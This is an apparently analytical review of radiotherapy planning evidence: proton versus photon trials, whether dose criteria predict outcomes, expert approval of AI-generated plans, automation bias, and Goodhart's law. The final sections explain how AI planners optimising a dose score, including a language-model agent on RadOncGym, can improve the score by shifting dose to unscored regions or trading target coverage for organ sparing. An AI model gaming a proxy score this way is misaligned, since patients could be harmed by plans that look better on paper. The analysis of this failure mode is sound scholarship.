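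Press accounts disagreed about which treatment did better. Targeted Oncology's *Proton Therapy Cuts Feeding Tube Dependence in Throat Cancer* (2026) reported an odds ratio of 0.23, a large advantage for protons. The odds are the number of patients with the problem divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is the proton group's odds divided by the IMRT group's. The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.80, which favors IMRT. OncLive's *IMPT and IMRT Yield Similar QOL and Disease Control in Oropharyngeal Cancer* (2026) shows that the 0.23 comes from an earlier study, which matched 50 proton patients with 100 similar IMRT patients.

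In TORPEdO, 21 of 119 proton patients and 4 of 59 IMRT patients had the combined outcome, according to OncoDaily's *TORPEdO Trial Evaluates Safer Radiotherapy for Oropharyngeal Cancer*. Almost all of these 25 patients had lost weight, and only 2% of each group still depended on a feeding tube. The difference was not statistically significant (97.5% confidence interval 0.75 to 10.4). Still, this interval lies entirely above the matched study's (0.07 to 0.73). The benefit found by matching patients by hand disappeared when treatment was assigned at random.

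The other main outcome was a quality-of-life score covering saliva, taste, chewing, swallowing, speech and appearance. It averaged 78.3 after protons and 77.1 after IMRT, and this difference was also not significant. OncoDaily reports that the proton plans had delivered less dose to organs at risk.

Protons did help during treatment and shortly afterwards, when 50% of the proton group and 72% of the IMRT group had severe side effects. This early benefit may even explain why the proton group later lost more weight. CancerNetwork's *Intensity-Modulated Radiation, Proton Therapy Show Similar OPSCC Outcomes* reports that 45% of proton patients ever had a feeding tube, against 58% of IMRT patients. The investigators suggest that patients who had finished treatment without a tube were reluctant to have one put in later, and so lost more weight.

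*Proton versus photon radiotherapy for patients with oropharyngeal cancer in the USA* (2025) reports on 440 patients with this throat cancer at 21 centres. Five years after treatment, 90.9% of the proton group and 81.0% of the photon (IMRT) group were alive. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the proton group divided by that in the IMRT group, was 0.58 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.99). Severe swallowing problems affected 31% of the proton group and 49% of the IMRT group. The figures were 33% and 45% for severe dry mouth, and 27% and 40% for dependence on a feeding tube.

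The survival result is hard to explain. Cancer came back about equally often in both groups, including distant spread in 9.1% and 8.9%, yet 9 proton patients and 18 IMRT patients died of progressing cancer. If the treatments were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. The investigators suggest that protons spared more immune cells, since a severe shortage of these cells was less common after protons (76% against 89%). This explanation fits the later analysis of RTOG 0617 but remains a hypothesis.

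Only 72% of the trial's patients assigned to protons and 62% of those assigned to IMRT received that treatment. Lebow and Shih report that many switched because of problems with insurance cover for protons. The survival comparison counted all patients in their assigned groups, which protects it from bias. The side-effect comparison counted only patients who had received their assigned treatment, so the proton group lost people whose insurers refused to pay and the IMRT group did not. This matters because income and insurance affect health in many ways. According to *Proton Therapy for HPV-Associated Oropharyngeal Cancers of the Head and Neck*, side effects were the main outcome in an earlier phase of the trial, but the investigators changed it to progression-free survival because doctors' grades of side effects seemed too subjective.

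The two trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. Protons lowered the use of feeding tubes by 13 percentage points in both, counting use at any time in TORPEdO. In TORPEdO, 95% of each group were alive after two years. The hazard ratio was 1.6, but its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.9, which includes the American result. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size between two trials even if the true effect were the same in both. Doctors can be fairly confident that protons make the months around treatment easier. It will take longer follow-up and the Danish and Swedish trials now under way to show whether protons save lives or leave survivors better off years later.

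**Breast cancer.** RadComp was designed to test whether protons cause less heart damage than photons, which takes many years to find out. It randomised 1,239 patients at 32 US centres. According to The ASCO Post's *Proton vs Photon Radiation Therapy for Nonmetastatic Breast Cancer*, the hypothesis is that protons will cut the rate of major cardiac events over ten years from 6.3% to 3.8%. The only results so far are on quality of life. ASTRO's *First randomized study comparing proton and photon radiation therapy for breast cancer* (2025) reported that it was similar in both groups up to six months. The cardiac results should arrive around 2030.

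Even then they may not settle the matter. If the hypothesis is exactly right, about 24 patients in the proton group and 39 in the other will have a cardiac event within ten years. A simple comparison of the two groups' rates would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. The predicted benefit is also large. If each gray of mean heart dose raises the rate by 7.4%, as in the Swedish and Danish data, a fall from 6.3% to 3.8% would require the X-ray plans to deliver a mean heart dose of about 9 Gy, even if the proton plans delivered none. Simona Shaitelman, who discussed the trial's results at the meeting where they were presented, asked for its dose data. Without those data, nobody can tell whether a null result means that heart dose matters little or that the two groups' heart doses were similar.

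### Can dose criteria tell good plans apart?

Dose criteria may be good at detecting bad plans but poor at ranking good ones, which would reconcile many of these results. This hypothesis fits TROG 02.02 and the dose grades in RTOG 0522, where patients with unacceptable plans did worse but outcomes for the top two grades were indistinguishable. PARSPORT's conventional plans would fail any modern parotid limit, and the patients who received them did much worse. In PARTIQoL, both groups had good plans and the same results.

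But a plan that does better on a criterion does not always give a better result, and plans that the usual criteria cannot rank can give different results. COSTAR's conventional plans exceeded the accepted limit for the cochlea, yet those patients heard about as well as the others. In RTOG 0617 the worse treatment gave the tumour more dose, so a criterion for tumour dose would have ranked it higher. In DARS both groups had good IMRT plans, but one group swallowed better. The usual criteria of the time could not have ranked those plans, because they differed in the dose to muscles that standard plans did not set out to spare. A criterion for dose to those muscles could have ranked them. The survival gap in the American throat-cancer trial, if it is confirmed, would be another example of a difference that the usual criteria missed.

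So the hypothesis holds best for underdosed targets. A dose limit for a healthy organ is only as reliable as the evidence about that organ, and COSTAR shows that a widely accepted limit can rest on too little evidence. Raising the dose beyond the range that earlier patients received is riskier still, because the relationship between dose and outcome in those patients may not hold at higher doses. These trials are too few, and their cancers and outcomes too different, to estimate trial-level surrogacy properly.

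The trials also can't show that all good plans are equally good. None of them tested an AI planner, but suppose such a planner lowered the mean parotid dose from 26 Gy to 24 Gy in every patient. On the Michigan and Utrecht curve, the risk to each gland would fall from 19% to 16%, a worthwhile gain from a change with no downside. A trial that followed one gland per patient would need more than 4,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and PARSPORT had 94.

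## Expert approval of AI-generated plans

Nobody has run a trial of that size on an AI planner. In most studies, researchers instead ask experienced oncologists whether they would treat a patient with the plan, which can be answered in weeks. The share of plans they approve is the plan acceptability rate. Like the dose criteria, it is a proxy for the outcome, but it rests on people's judgement. The oncologist judges whether the plan suits the patient, while the physical check, in which a physicist measures the dose, tests only whether the machine can deliver it.

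### What a reviewer can see

A dose-volume histogram doesn't show where a hot spot is, but a reviewer can see it on the scan. A reviewer can also notice that a target contour stops too soon, and can decide which criterion to miss when a plan can't meet them all.

Above all, the reviewer may know the patient. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes planning software at Stanford that has trouble accounting for a patient's earlier radiotherapy. If an earlier course gave the spinal cord 40 Gy, a new plan that gives it 45 Gy would, on its own, meet the usual limit of 50 Gy, but an oncologist who had read the notes would reject it.

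The reviewer doesn't know how the patient will fare, and experience is a weak guide because oncologists get much better feedback on what their colleagues approve than on what works. They hear within days when a colleague dislikes a plan. If a tumour comes back, they learn of it years later and usually can't tell whether the plan was to blame.

"Acceptable" means different things in different studies. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes software that plans implants of radioactive seeds in the prostate. The reported acceptability was 90%, but that includes the 30% of plans that needed major modification. Excluding those plans would lower the figure to 60%.

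### A preference that shrank when patients were waiting

McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published the best-known blinded comparison in 2021. Their software learned from the plans of 99 earlier prostate cancer patients. For each new patient, it finds the most similar earlier patients and works out a treatment from their plans.

Oncologists compared the software's plan with a human planner's for 100 patients, without knowing which was which. They found 89% of the AI plans acceptable and preferred the AI plan in 72% of the comparisons, according to UHN (2021), the hospital network that includes the centre. The planning process took 47 hours instead of 118.

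The oncologists chose the AI plan 72% of the time overall, but less often when their choice would determine a patient's treatment. They chose it 83% of the time for patients who had already finished treatment and 61% of the time for patients about to start.

Judging from the overall average, each group had about 50 patients. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap of 22 percentage points about one time in a hundred. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size could be from 5 to 39 points. With only 50 patients, 61% is not clearly different from an even split.

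Tom Purdie, a medical physicist who helped lead the study, suggested that doctors may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. That seems plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors didn't know which plan was the AI's. Extra caution could only count against the AI plans if they looked different. Perhaps the AI plans had a recognisable style, and cautious doctors preferred what they were used to. Or perhaps doctors looked more closely and found real faults that they had overlooked when it was only an exercise.

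Doctors' judgement of the plans was better in the exercise if they were falling back on habit in the clinic, but better in the clinic if they found real faults there. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* calls the AI plans that doctors chose less often "quantitatively superior", which might point to habit. But a good reason to reject those plans would be something the measurements don't capture.

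The human plans may also have changed. Planners may have tried harder for the new patients than they had on the old cases if they knew their plans would compete with a machine's. UHN describes the two groups of patients as similar, but they were different people with different plans.

*A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, enrolled 61 patients with brain tumours who were about to start treatment. Oncologists usually chose between two human plans and one AI plan. AI plans made up 34.5% of the options and 36.1% of the choices, so the oncologists showed no clear preference.

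Tsang and colleagues also asked the oncologists to guess which plan was the machine's, and 28 of 58 guesses were right. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 40. Tsang and colleagues treat this as a weak trend, but it suggests that the blinding was imperfect. If so, the oncologists sometimes recognised the AI plans and chose them anyway, perhaps because they had got used to them. By 2021 the hospital was already treating most of its prostate patients with AI plans. It had spent more than two years getting staff comfortable with the software, which had taken six months to build.

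Neither study reported which choices turned out better for the patients.

### ARCHERY's test of acceptability

ARCHERY is the largest test of plan acceptability so far. Between December 2023 and December 2025, six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa enrolled more than 1,000 patients with cervical, prostate or head-and-neck cancer. Each hospital planned and delivered treatment as usual, while the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, made a second plan for each patient from the same scan. For head-and-neck patients, a doctor outlined the visible tumour and the software outlined the wider region at risk. For prostate patients, the software outlined the target.

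The protocol by Aggarwal and colleagues sets out two scores for each automated plan:

| Score | Contours | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No edits needed | Meets all mandatory and optimal limits |
| 3 | Minor edits, with no major effect on the outcome expected | Meets all mandatory limits but misses some optimal ones |
| 2 | Major edits, without which the chance of cure may fall or side effects may increase | Departs from the protocol in a way that may do the same |
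| 1 | As for 2, but the doctor could not reasonably have avoided the problem | As for 2, but unavoidable |

A plan is acceptable only if both scores are 3 or 4. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, score the contours independently. If one accepts them and the other doesn't, a third decides.

A computer checks the dose against the limits. Two reviewers look at the dose only if the plan misses a limit, to decide whether the miss is justified, for example by a very large tumour. So for a plan that meets every limit, the dose half of "acceptability" adds nothing to the dose criteria, and no expert has to look at where the dose falls.

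The contour half of ARCHERY does rely on reviewers' judgement. To give a contour a score of 3, the reviewer has to predict that its flaw won't have a major effect on the patient's outcome. ARCHERY could not test whether these predictions were right.

Aggarwal presented the cervical and prostate results on 18 May 2026, according to *Highlights* (2026), the congress programme of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO). King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the software produced high-standard plans in more than 95% of cervical cases and 85% of prostate cases. The head-and-neck results were due later in 2026 but do not seem to have appeared by early December.

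In the protocol, the researchers expected 95% of plans to be acceptable and set a target of a lower confidence limit above 90%, which required about 330 patients for each type of cancer. With that many patients, a result of 95% has a confidence interval of roughly 93% to 97%, so the cervical plans met the target. The prostate plans clearly missed it, because a result of 85% has an interval of roughly 81% to 89%.

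King's College London nevertheless calls the prostate result of 85% "suitable for routine use in the clinical setting". The investigators had warned in the protocol that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate such as 80%. The definition of the outcome doesn't seem to have changed. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), was reworded in July 2025, but the new wording matches the 2023 protocol. The investigators judged the prostate result more leniently than they had planned to.

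One argument for leniency is that a doctor would review every plan before treatment, so a bad draft should waste time but not harm anyone. Another is that planners are scarce, which is partly why only about 10% of the people who need radiotherapy in low-income countries get it. In ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort* (2026), Aggarwal said the software could cut planning from many hours, spread over several weeks, to just over an hour.

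When a local doctor reviews AI-generated drafts, safety depends on how many bad drafts the doctor catches, which ARCHERY didn't measure. If 85% of prostate plans needed no major edits, 150 of every 1,000 would still need them. A doctor who caught nine in ten of these would approve the other 15, each with a flaw that might reduce the chance of cure.

The 85% figure is also hard to judge because the panel didn't score the manual plans. In TROG 02.02, reviewers found that about a quarter of the human-made plans broke the trial's rules.

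### Why ARCHERY followed no patients

ARCHERY couldn't have measured the outcomes of AI plans, because no patient received one. But Aggarwal and colleagues also argue that there was little to measure: if a plan meets validated criteria, they expect no important difference in tumour control or side effects. Their reasoning needs three premises:

1. Patients do well when their plans follow the contouring guidelines and dose limits.
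2. Two plans that both follow them don't differ in any other way that matters much to the patient.
3. The review can tell whether a plan follows them.

If all three hold, an approved AI plan should serve a patient about as well as an approved manual one.

TROG 02.02 supports the claim that good plans are associated with good results, at least for the target. The claim that approved plans are interchangeable is more doubtful. The dose grades in RTOG 0522 support it, but the swallowing results in DARS are evidence against it.

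The best defence of the interchangeability claim is that an AI plan delivers the same kind of treatment as a human plan. The machine, the radiation and the prescription are the same, and tissue responds to the dose no matter who chose the beams. Planning software that learned from human plans should mostly produce plans like the ones humans already make. Protons and 74 Gy for lung cancer were different because they took patients beyond doctors' experience. Aggarwal and colleagues also rule out only important differences. Looking for small ones would take thousands of patients and several years, and it would be hard to ask a hospital with almost no planners to wait that long.

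This defence works less well against a small, consistent software error. Doctors' habits vary, so one doctor's long contours partly balance another's short ones. A program used in a hundred hospitals makes the same error in all of them. Suppose it drew every target a few millimetres short and every reviewer considered the correction a minor edit. All the plans would score 3, acceptability would be 100%, and a few patients in every hundred might relapse because of the error.

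Another reason Aggarwal and colleagues give for not comparing outcomes is that hospitals position their patients with different accuracy. That would spoil a comparison between hospitals. But if each hospital randomly assigned its own patients to AI or manual plans, poor positioning would affect both groups alike. It would make a difference in outcomes harder to detect without favouring either kind of plan.

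### Smaller targets in Heidelberg

A study of 22 prostate patients in Heidelberg found roughly this kind of error, or at least a consistent difference. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026), staff contoured and planned each case as usual, then software did the whole job again with no human help. Oncologists who hadn't drawn the targets compared the results without knowing which was which.

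| | Usual workflow | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Plan acceptable | 21 of 22 (95%) | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| Target contour rated good | 14 | 10 |
| Median target volume, before the safety margin | 68.3 cm³ | 54.2 cm³ |
| Dose coverage of the target rated good | 19 | 22 |
| Plan chosen for treatment | 11 | 4 |
| Average preparation time | 87 minutes | 9 minutes |

The oncologists called the plans equivalent for six patients and rejected both for one.

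The automated plans had worse target contours but better target coverage, because coverage is measured inside the plan's own contour and a smaller target is easier to cover. On average, the automated target contained only 78% of the tissue in the conventional one, and even a perfect coverage score does not measure coverage of the other 22%. The physical check did not reveal the worse contours either, since every plan the oncologists selected passed it, whichever workflow had produced it.

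Here the reviewers noticed something that the dose figures and the measurement had not shown. They chose the usual plan more often, mainly because the automated targets were smaller. Even so, they rated 20 of the 22 automated targets acceptable.

Neugebauer and colleagues caution that the software's smaller targets aren't necessarily worse. Staff could use MRI for ten of the patients and a specialised PET scan for five, while the software used only the CT, and oncologists themselves disagree about prostate targets. The smaller target would spare the bladder and rectum, and would be better if the tissue it left out contained no cancer. If that tissue did contain cancer, some patients would relapse. They want a doctor to check every automated target before approval, which is sensible, but checking won't show which size is right.

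### A thousand plans at Stanford

Automated planning has done better at Stanford, where doctors still draw the contours and the software only makes the plan. Before Stanford introduced the software in April 2020, five oncologists reviewed automated and human plans for ten earlier head-and-neck patients without knowing which was which. They accepted the automated plans in 94% of their ratings and the human plans in 86%. For seven patients, most of the oncologists preferred the automated plan, and for two, most preferred the human plan. The difference in acceptance was three rejections versus seven, across only ten patients, so it isn't strong evidence that the automated plans were better.

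Kovalchuk and colleagues then compared the last 500 patients with manual plans and the first 500 with automated ones. Target coverage stayed about the same, while several organs received less dose:

| Average dose | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Parotid on the tumour side, mean | 34.0 Gy | 30.0 Gy |
| Other parotid, mean | 19.6 Gy | 18.2 Gy |
| Brainstem, maximum | 29.8 Gy | 26.2 Gy |
| Larynx, mean | 32.2 Gy | 30.3 Gy |

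Some of the difference between the two groups may have other causes, because they were treated in different years and throat cancers fell from 35% to 28% of cases. Staff could also adjust the automated plans by hand, so the results reflect the software and its users together.

Stanford collected no data on side effects. The risk to the tumour-side parotid should fall from about 40% to 33% on the Michigan and Utrecht curve, after allowing for the wide spread of doses between patients. A saliva test a year after treatment, with 500 patients in each group, would have had a slightly better than even chance of detecting that drop. It would have tested whether patients benefited from the better numbers, though not in a randomised trial.

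### First results from patients

Researchers in Groningen compared side effects in 88 throat-cancer patients whose proton plans came from a deep-learning system, with manual adjustments where needed, and 132 whose plans were manual. Their study, in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), found severe swallowing problems in the last week of treatment in 49% of the AI group and 46% of the manual group. Moderate or severe dry mouth affected 43% and 42%, respectively.

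The result is reassuring but imprecise, because with groups of this size the true rate of severe swallowing problems could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower with AI plans to 16 points higher. The patients weren't randomised, and follow-up stopped at six months. Mean organ doses were also similar in the two groups, except in one throat muscle, so anyone judging by dose would have expected similar side effects.

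The Mayo Clinic has run a randomised trial, NCT05979883, with 204 head-and-neck patients. The main outcome is the patients' rating of their swallowing three months after treatment, according to trials.co's *Randomized Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning*. Doctors also grade swallowing problems, dry mouth and mouth pain, and the researchers compare planning time and a plan-quality score calculated from the doses to five organs.

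The AI has a fairly small role in this trial. A human makes the plan in both groups. In the AI group, the program RapidPlan then lists possible improvements, and the planner amends the plan. Planners may learn from these suggestions and make better plans for the comparison group too, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

The randomisation also changes as the trial goes on, to give staff time to learn the new method. Among the first third of patients, three go to usual planning for every one who goes to AI-assisted planning. The middle third is split evenly, and for the last third the ratio is reversed. With 68 patients in each third, the numbers work out like this:

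| Patients enrolled | Usual planning | AI-assisted planning |
|---|---|---|
| First 68 | 51 | 17 |
| Next 68 | 34 | 34 |
| Last 68 | 17 | 51 |

Half of the usual-planning patients therefore come from the first third of the trial, and half of the AI-assisted patients come from the last third. If care improved for any other reason during those two years, a simple comparison would make the AI seem responsible for the improvement. The researchers plan a second analysis that accounts for enrolment date.

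Mayo Clinic's *A Randomized Evaluation Of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning* lists no publications, and no results from the trial seem to have come out by early December 2026. Biotech Hunter's entry under the same title gives the trial's completion date as 16 December 2025.

A null result would be only weak evidence that RapidPlan's suggestions make no difference to patients. If swallowing scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on their 100-point scale, 204 patients are enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. In DARS, cutting the dose to one throat muscle by more than 20 Gy improved scores on a different questionnaire by about 7 points, and RapidPlan's suggestions probably change doses by much less. Three months is also too early to see most late toxicity.

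### How far reviewers agree

A plan that one oncologist has approved often fails to satisfy another. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 14 head-and-neck specialists reviewed plans for 50 patients. The specialists called 88% of the plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant usable, but only 78% of the clinical plans, which oncologists had already approved and used to treat patients. Oncologists disagree even more about contours. Mayo Clinic reported that oncologists found 90% of a model's organ contours ready to use with minor or no revision, compared with 53% of manual ones.

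So an acceptability rate depends partly on who did the reviewing. ARCHERY plans to measure this with the kappa statistic, which compares how often two reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when reviewers agree on most plans. Suppose two reviewers each accept 95% of plans and agree on 92% of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only 0.16. They both reject 1% of the plans and disagree on another 8%, so they rarely agree on which plans are bad.

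Reviewers may also approve a plan without noticing that a better one was possible. *Analysis of EORTC-1219-DAHANCA-29 trial plans* (2018) used a model built from 177 earlier plans to check organ sparing in 100 plans from a head-and-neck trial, because general quality review may not detect that a planner could have spared an organ better. In routine practice, the oncologist often sees only one plan and has nothing to compare it with.

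### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The blinded studies can't measure it, because their reviewers didn't know which plans came from a machine. In a clinic, the oncologist knows that the draft on the screen came from software that has usually been right before, and other patients are waiting. An oncologist reviewing that single plan might well miss a target that is too short, even if they would have spotted it when comparing two plans.

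A simple, direct test would be to plant known errors in AI drafts, give the drafts to oncologists as ordinary work, and count how many errors they catch. None of the studies described here did this. The nearest good evidence comes from a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Checking a contour takes longer than rating a mammogram, so the effect may be smaller in radiotherapy, but it would be surprising if there were none.

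In a study without planted errors, automation bias can look like an improvement. ASCO AI in Oncology's *AI Auto-Segmentation Narrows the Gap Between Trainee and Attending Contours* (2026) reports that trainees' and senior doctors' contours are closer together when AI draws the first outline. The trainees may be drawing better contours, but the gap would also narrow if both groups left the same AI draft mostly unchanged, including its mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need contours that senior doctors had drawn without seeing the draft.

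Such contours are becoming scarce. In Heidelberg, staff already started from AI contours of the healthy organs in their usual workflow and corrected them where needed, so for those organs the study compared AI contours with edited AI contours.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer misses a given flaw 20% of the time, a majority of three will miss it about 10% of the time, and a majority of eleven only about 1%. ARCHERY's rule of calling in a third reviewer to settle a disagreement gives the same result as a majority vote of three.

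But some flaws are invisible to everyone, because the whole profession believes the same thing. Suppose this is true of 10% of flawed plans, and that reviewers miss any other flaw independently 20% of the time:

| Reviewers | Flawed plans that a majority approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 11 | 11% |
| Any larger number | Never below 10% |

Kappa can't reveal the problem either, since reviewers who share a mistaken belief agree with each other perfectly.

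In a real example, PARSPORT's parotid-sparing plans sent dose to the back of the skull. The researchers did not check the dose there until patients reported being tired, and a panel of the planners' colleagues would probably not have checked it either. A network trained on those plans would have learned to send dose to the same place, and the same panel would have approved the result.

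## What happens when an optimiser is trained on dose criteria

PARSPORT's planners sent dose to the back of the skull by accident. An AI planner that optimises a numerical score can improve that score by moving dose from regions the score covers to regions it leaves out. It can also try far more plans than a person would.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

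Every proxy is imperfect, but the random errors in a noisy proxy do little damage when someone optimises it. Suppose a clinic always picks the plan with the lowest reported parotid dose, and the reported doses contain random errors. If the true doses vary between plans with a standard deviation of 2 Gy and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 Gy, a plan reported as 5 Gy below average is really about 4 Gy below it. The clinic gets a smaller reduction than reported, but a lower reported dose still means a lower true dose on average, however many plans the clinic compares.

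It is worse if the proxy leaves out something that the optimiser can change. Take a planner whose score is the number of grays it removes from the parotid. The first 5 Gy cost nothing, because the starting plan was inefficient. After that, each further gray off the parotid adds 2 Gy to a nearby region that the score ignores, where a gray does just as much harm:

| Dose taken off the parotid (the score) | Dose added elsewhere | Net benefit |
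|---|---|---|
| 0 Gy | 0 Gy | 0 |
| 5 Gy | 0 Gy | 5 |
| 8 Gy | 6 Gy | 2 |
| 10 Gy | 10 Gy | 0 |
| 12 Gy | 14 Gy | −2 |

If human planners never cut the parotid dose by more than the 5 Gy that can be removed without a trade-off, a lower parotid dose always means a better result in their plans. A researcher who studied those plans would call the score an excellent guide. It becomes a bad guide only when someone cuts the dose further than the planners did.

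In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated problems, such as finding a way across a grid. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random, along with a series of proxies that ranged from very similar to it to largely unrelated. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often a radiotherapy planner would go wrong.

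Their explanation of the fall is more useful here. In these problems, all the possible strategies together form a solid with flat faces. The optimiser starts inside it and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, this first stretch improves both. When the optimiser reaches a face, an improvement that required no trade-off has run out, and it has to move along the face instead. This new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. In the parotid example, the planner reaches the face at 5 Gy. Optimising harder leads to more faces, and at each one the change of direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

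Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. The optimiser tracks how much the proxy rises for each unit of distance it moves, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the parotid example, θ is 45 degrees, so the optimiser stops when the rate falls below 0.71 times the steepest rate. Up to 5 Gy, the score rises by 1 for every gray of movement. Beyond 5 Gy, gaining one point requires changing one dose by 1 Gy and the other by 2 Gy, a distance of √5 or 2.24 Gy. The rate therefore drops to 0.45, and the rule stops the planner at 5 Gy, which is the right place to stop.

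The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. This is because it has to stop early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle. If the extra dose elsewhere turned out to be harmless, stopping at 5 Gy would needlessly give up further improvement. The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. In radiotherapy, that means knowing how far the dose score and the patient's outcome can diverge, which is hard to establish without years of follow-up.

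### How AI planners are scored

RadOncGym scores a plan by how far it misses the criteria:

$$J = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max(v_c,\, 0)$$

*C* is the set of criteria that apply to the patient, and *v<sub>c</sub>* is the number of grays by which the plan misses criterion *c*. If the plan does better than the criterion requires, *v<sub>c</sub>* is negative and counts as zero. A lower *J* is better. *C* contains up to ten criteria: near-maximum doses for the brainstem, spinal cord and jaw; mean doses for the two parotids, the larynx and the oesophagus; and a minimum dose to 99% of each of three targets. The language model isn't trained on this score, but it searches for weights that lower it for one patient at a time, which puts the same kind of pressure on the plan as training would.

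Miao and colleagues published the record of one such search. After the first full run of the optimiser, the right parotid was 7.6 Gy over its limit, the left was 9.6 Gy over, and the high-dose target was 6.0 Gy short. Nine criteria applied to this patient, so *J* was 23.1/9, or 2.57 Gy. The next full run lowered *J* to 2.22 Gy. Nearly nine-tenths of that improvement came from the right parotid, while the target's shortfall only fell from 5.97 Gy to 5.96 Gy.

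This formula counts a gray too little in the tumour the same as a gray too much in a salivary gland, although the first may lead to a relapse and the second to a dry mouth. The model is instructed to protect target coverage first, but when the search ends, the software picks the fully calculated plan with the lowest *J*, and *J* gives target coverage no priority.

The formula also ignores everything below a limit. Mean parotid doses of 25.9 Gy and 15 Gy both score zero, although the Michigan and Utrecht curve puts their risks at 19% and 6%. With two glands, the score can even prefer the worse plan:

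| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean parotid doses | 26 and 26 Gy | 15 and 27 Gy |
| *J*, if all ten criteria apply and the rest pass | 0 | 0.1 Gy |
| Predicted risk for each gland | 19% and 19% | 6% and 21% |
| One gland below 20 Gy, or both below 25 Gy | No | Yes |

The last row is QUANTEC's advice. Plan B follows it and would probably leave the patient with more saliva, but an optimiser that minimises *J* would choose plan A.

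Madondo and colleagues trained their proton planner on the more detailed 150-point score and tested it on eight patients whose anatomy had changed during treatment. Plans from the better of their two training methods averaged 141.5 points, compared with 136.3 for a human planner's new plans, and scored higher for all eight patients. The comparison used the same score as the training, so it favours the system.

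The organ doses suggest that the planner had little to gain from reducing a dose already below its limit. Among the ten parotid glands of five of these patients, three were over the 26 Gy limit in the manual plans, at 34.6, 32.7 and 28.4 Gy. The AI brought them down to 23.9, 25.7 and 25.8 Gy. One gland was at exactly 26.0 Gy and went to 22.7. The other six were already under the limit, and the AI gave each of them slightly more dose, by 0.1 to 1.1 Gy. This may be partly because it is harder to take dose off a gland that has already been spared, but a planner with little to gain below the limit would also be expected to produce this pattern.

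The score also determined which organ the plan favoured. In one patient, the manual plan gave the full prescribed dose to 99.1% of the lowest-dose target, and the AI plan to only 97.5%, just under the goal of 98%. But the AI plan cut the mean dose to the right submandibular gland from 67 Gy to 38 Gy, and gained almost three points. Many oncologists might accept that trade-off, but they would first want to see where the underdosed tissue was, which a planner that sees only dose-volume histograms can't check.

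### What the RadOncGym agent achieved

RadOncGym tested the agent on 600 cases, made by pairing each of 60 patients with dose predictions from ten models. In each case, the agent had up to 16 turns to propose weights. It received an estimate from the fast verifier on every turn and could run the optimiser in full up to three times.

With all twelve weights left at 1, *J* averaged about 1.65 Gy. The main agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, cut this by 0.61 Gy. The best of the four standard search methods cut it by 0.23 Gy with the same number of turns and full runs. With 16 full runs, that method cut it by 0.65 Gy but took more than four times as long as the agent. Part of the agent's advantage came from making better use of few turns, since one standard method's reduction rose from 0.16 to 0.48 Gy when Miao and colleagues allowed it 64 turns.

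The agent also met more of the criteria than the expert plans did:

| Plans | Criteria met | Plans that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 73.7% | 15.0% |
| All weights left at 1 | 77.9% | 13.0% |
| Agent | 82.0% | 20.5% |

The agent's higher score is weak evidence that it plans better than the experts, because the plans in the middle row, which nobody had tuned, also met more criteria than the experts' plans. Either untuned software already outperforms experts or, much more likely, the share of criteria met is a poor measure of what the experts were trying to achieve. An expert's plan can score lower because the expert chose to miss one limit to protect something that isn't on the list, or accepted a parotid at 27 Gy to bring the other one down to 15 Gy.

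The plans being compared are also at different stages. The agent's plans exist only as beam intensities in a research model. No one has turned them into instructions for a real machine, recalculated the dose with clinical software or measured it. Miao and colleagues describe the improvements as benchmark gains, not as evidence of clinical benefit.

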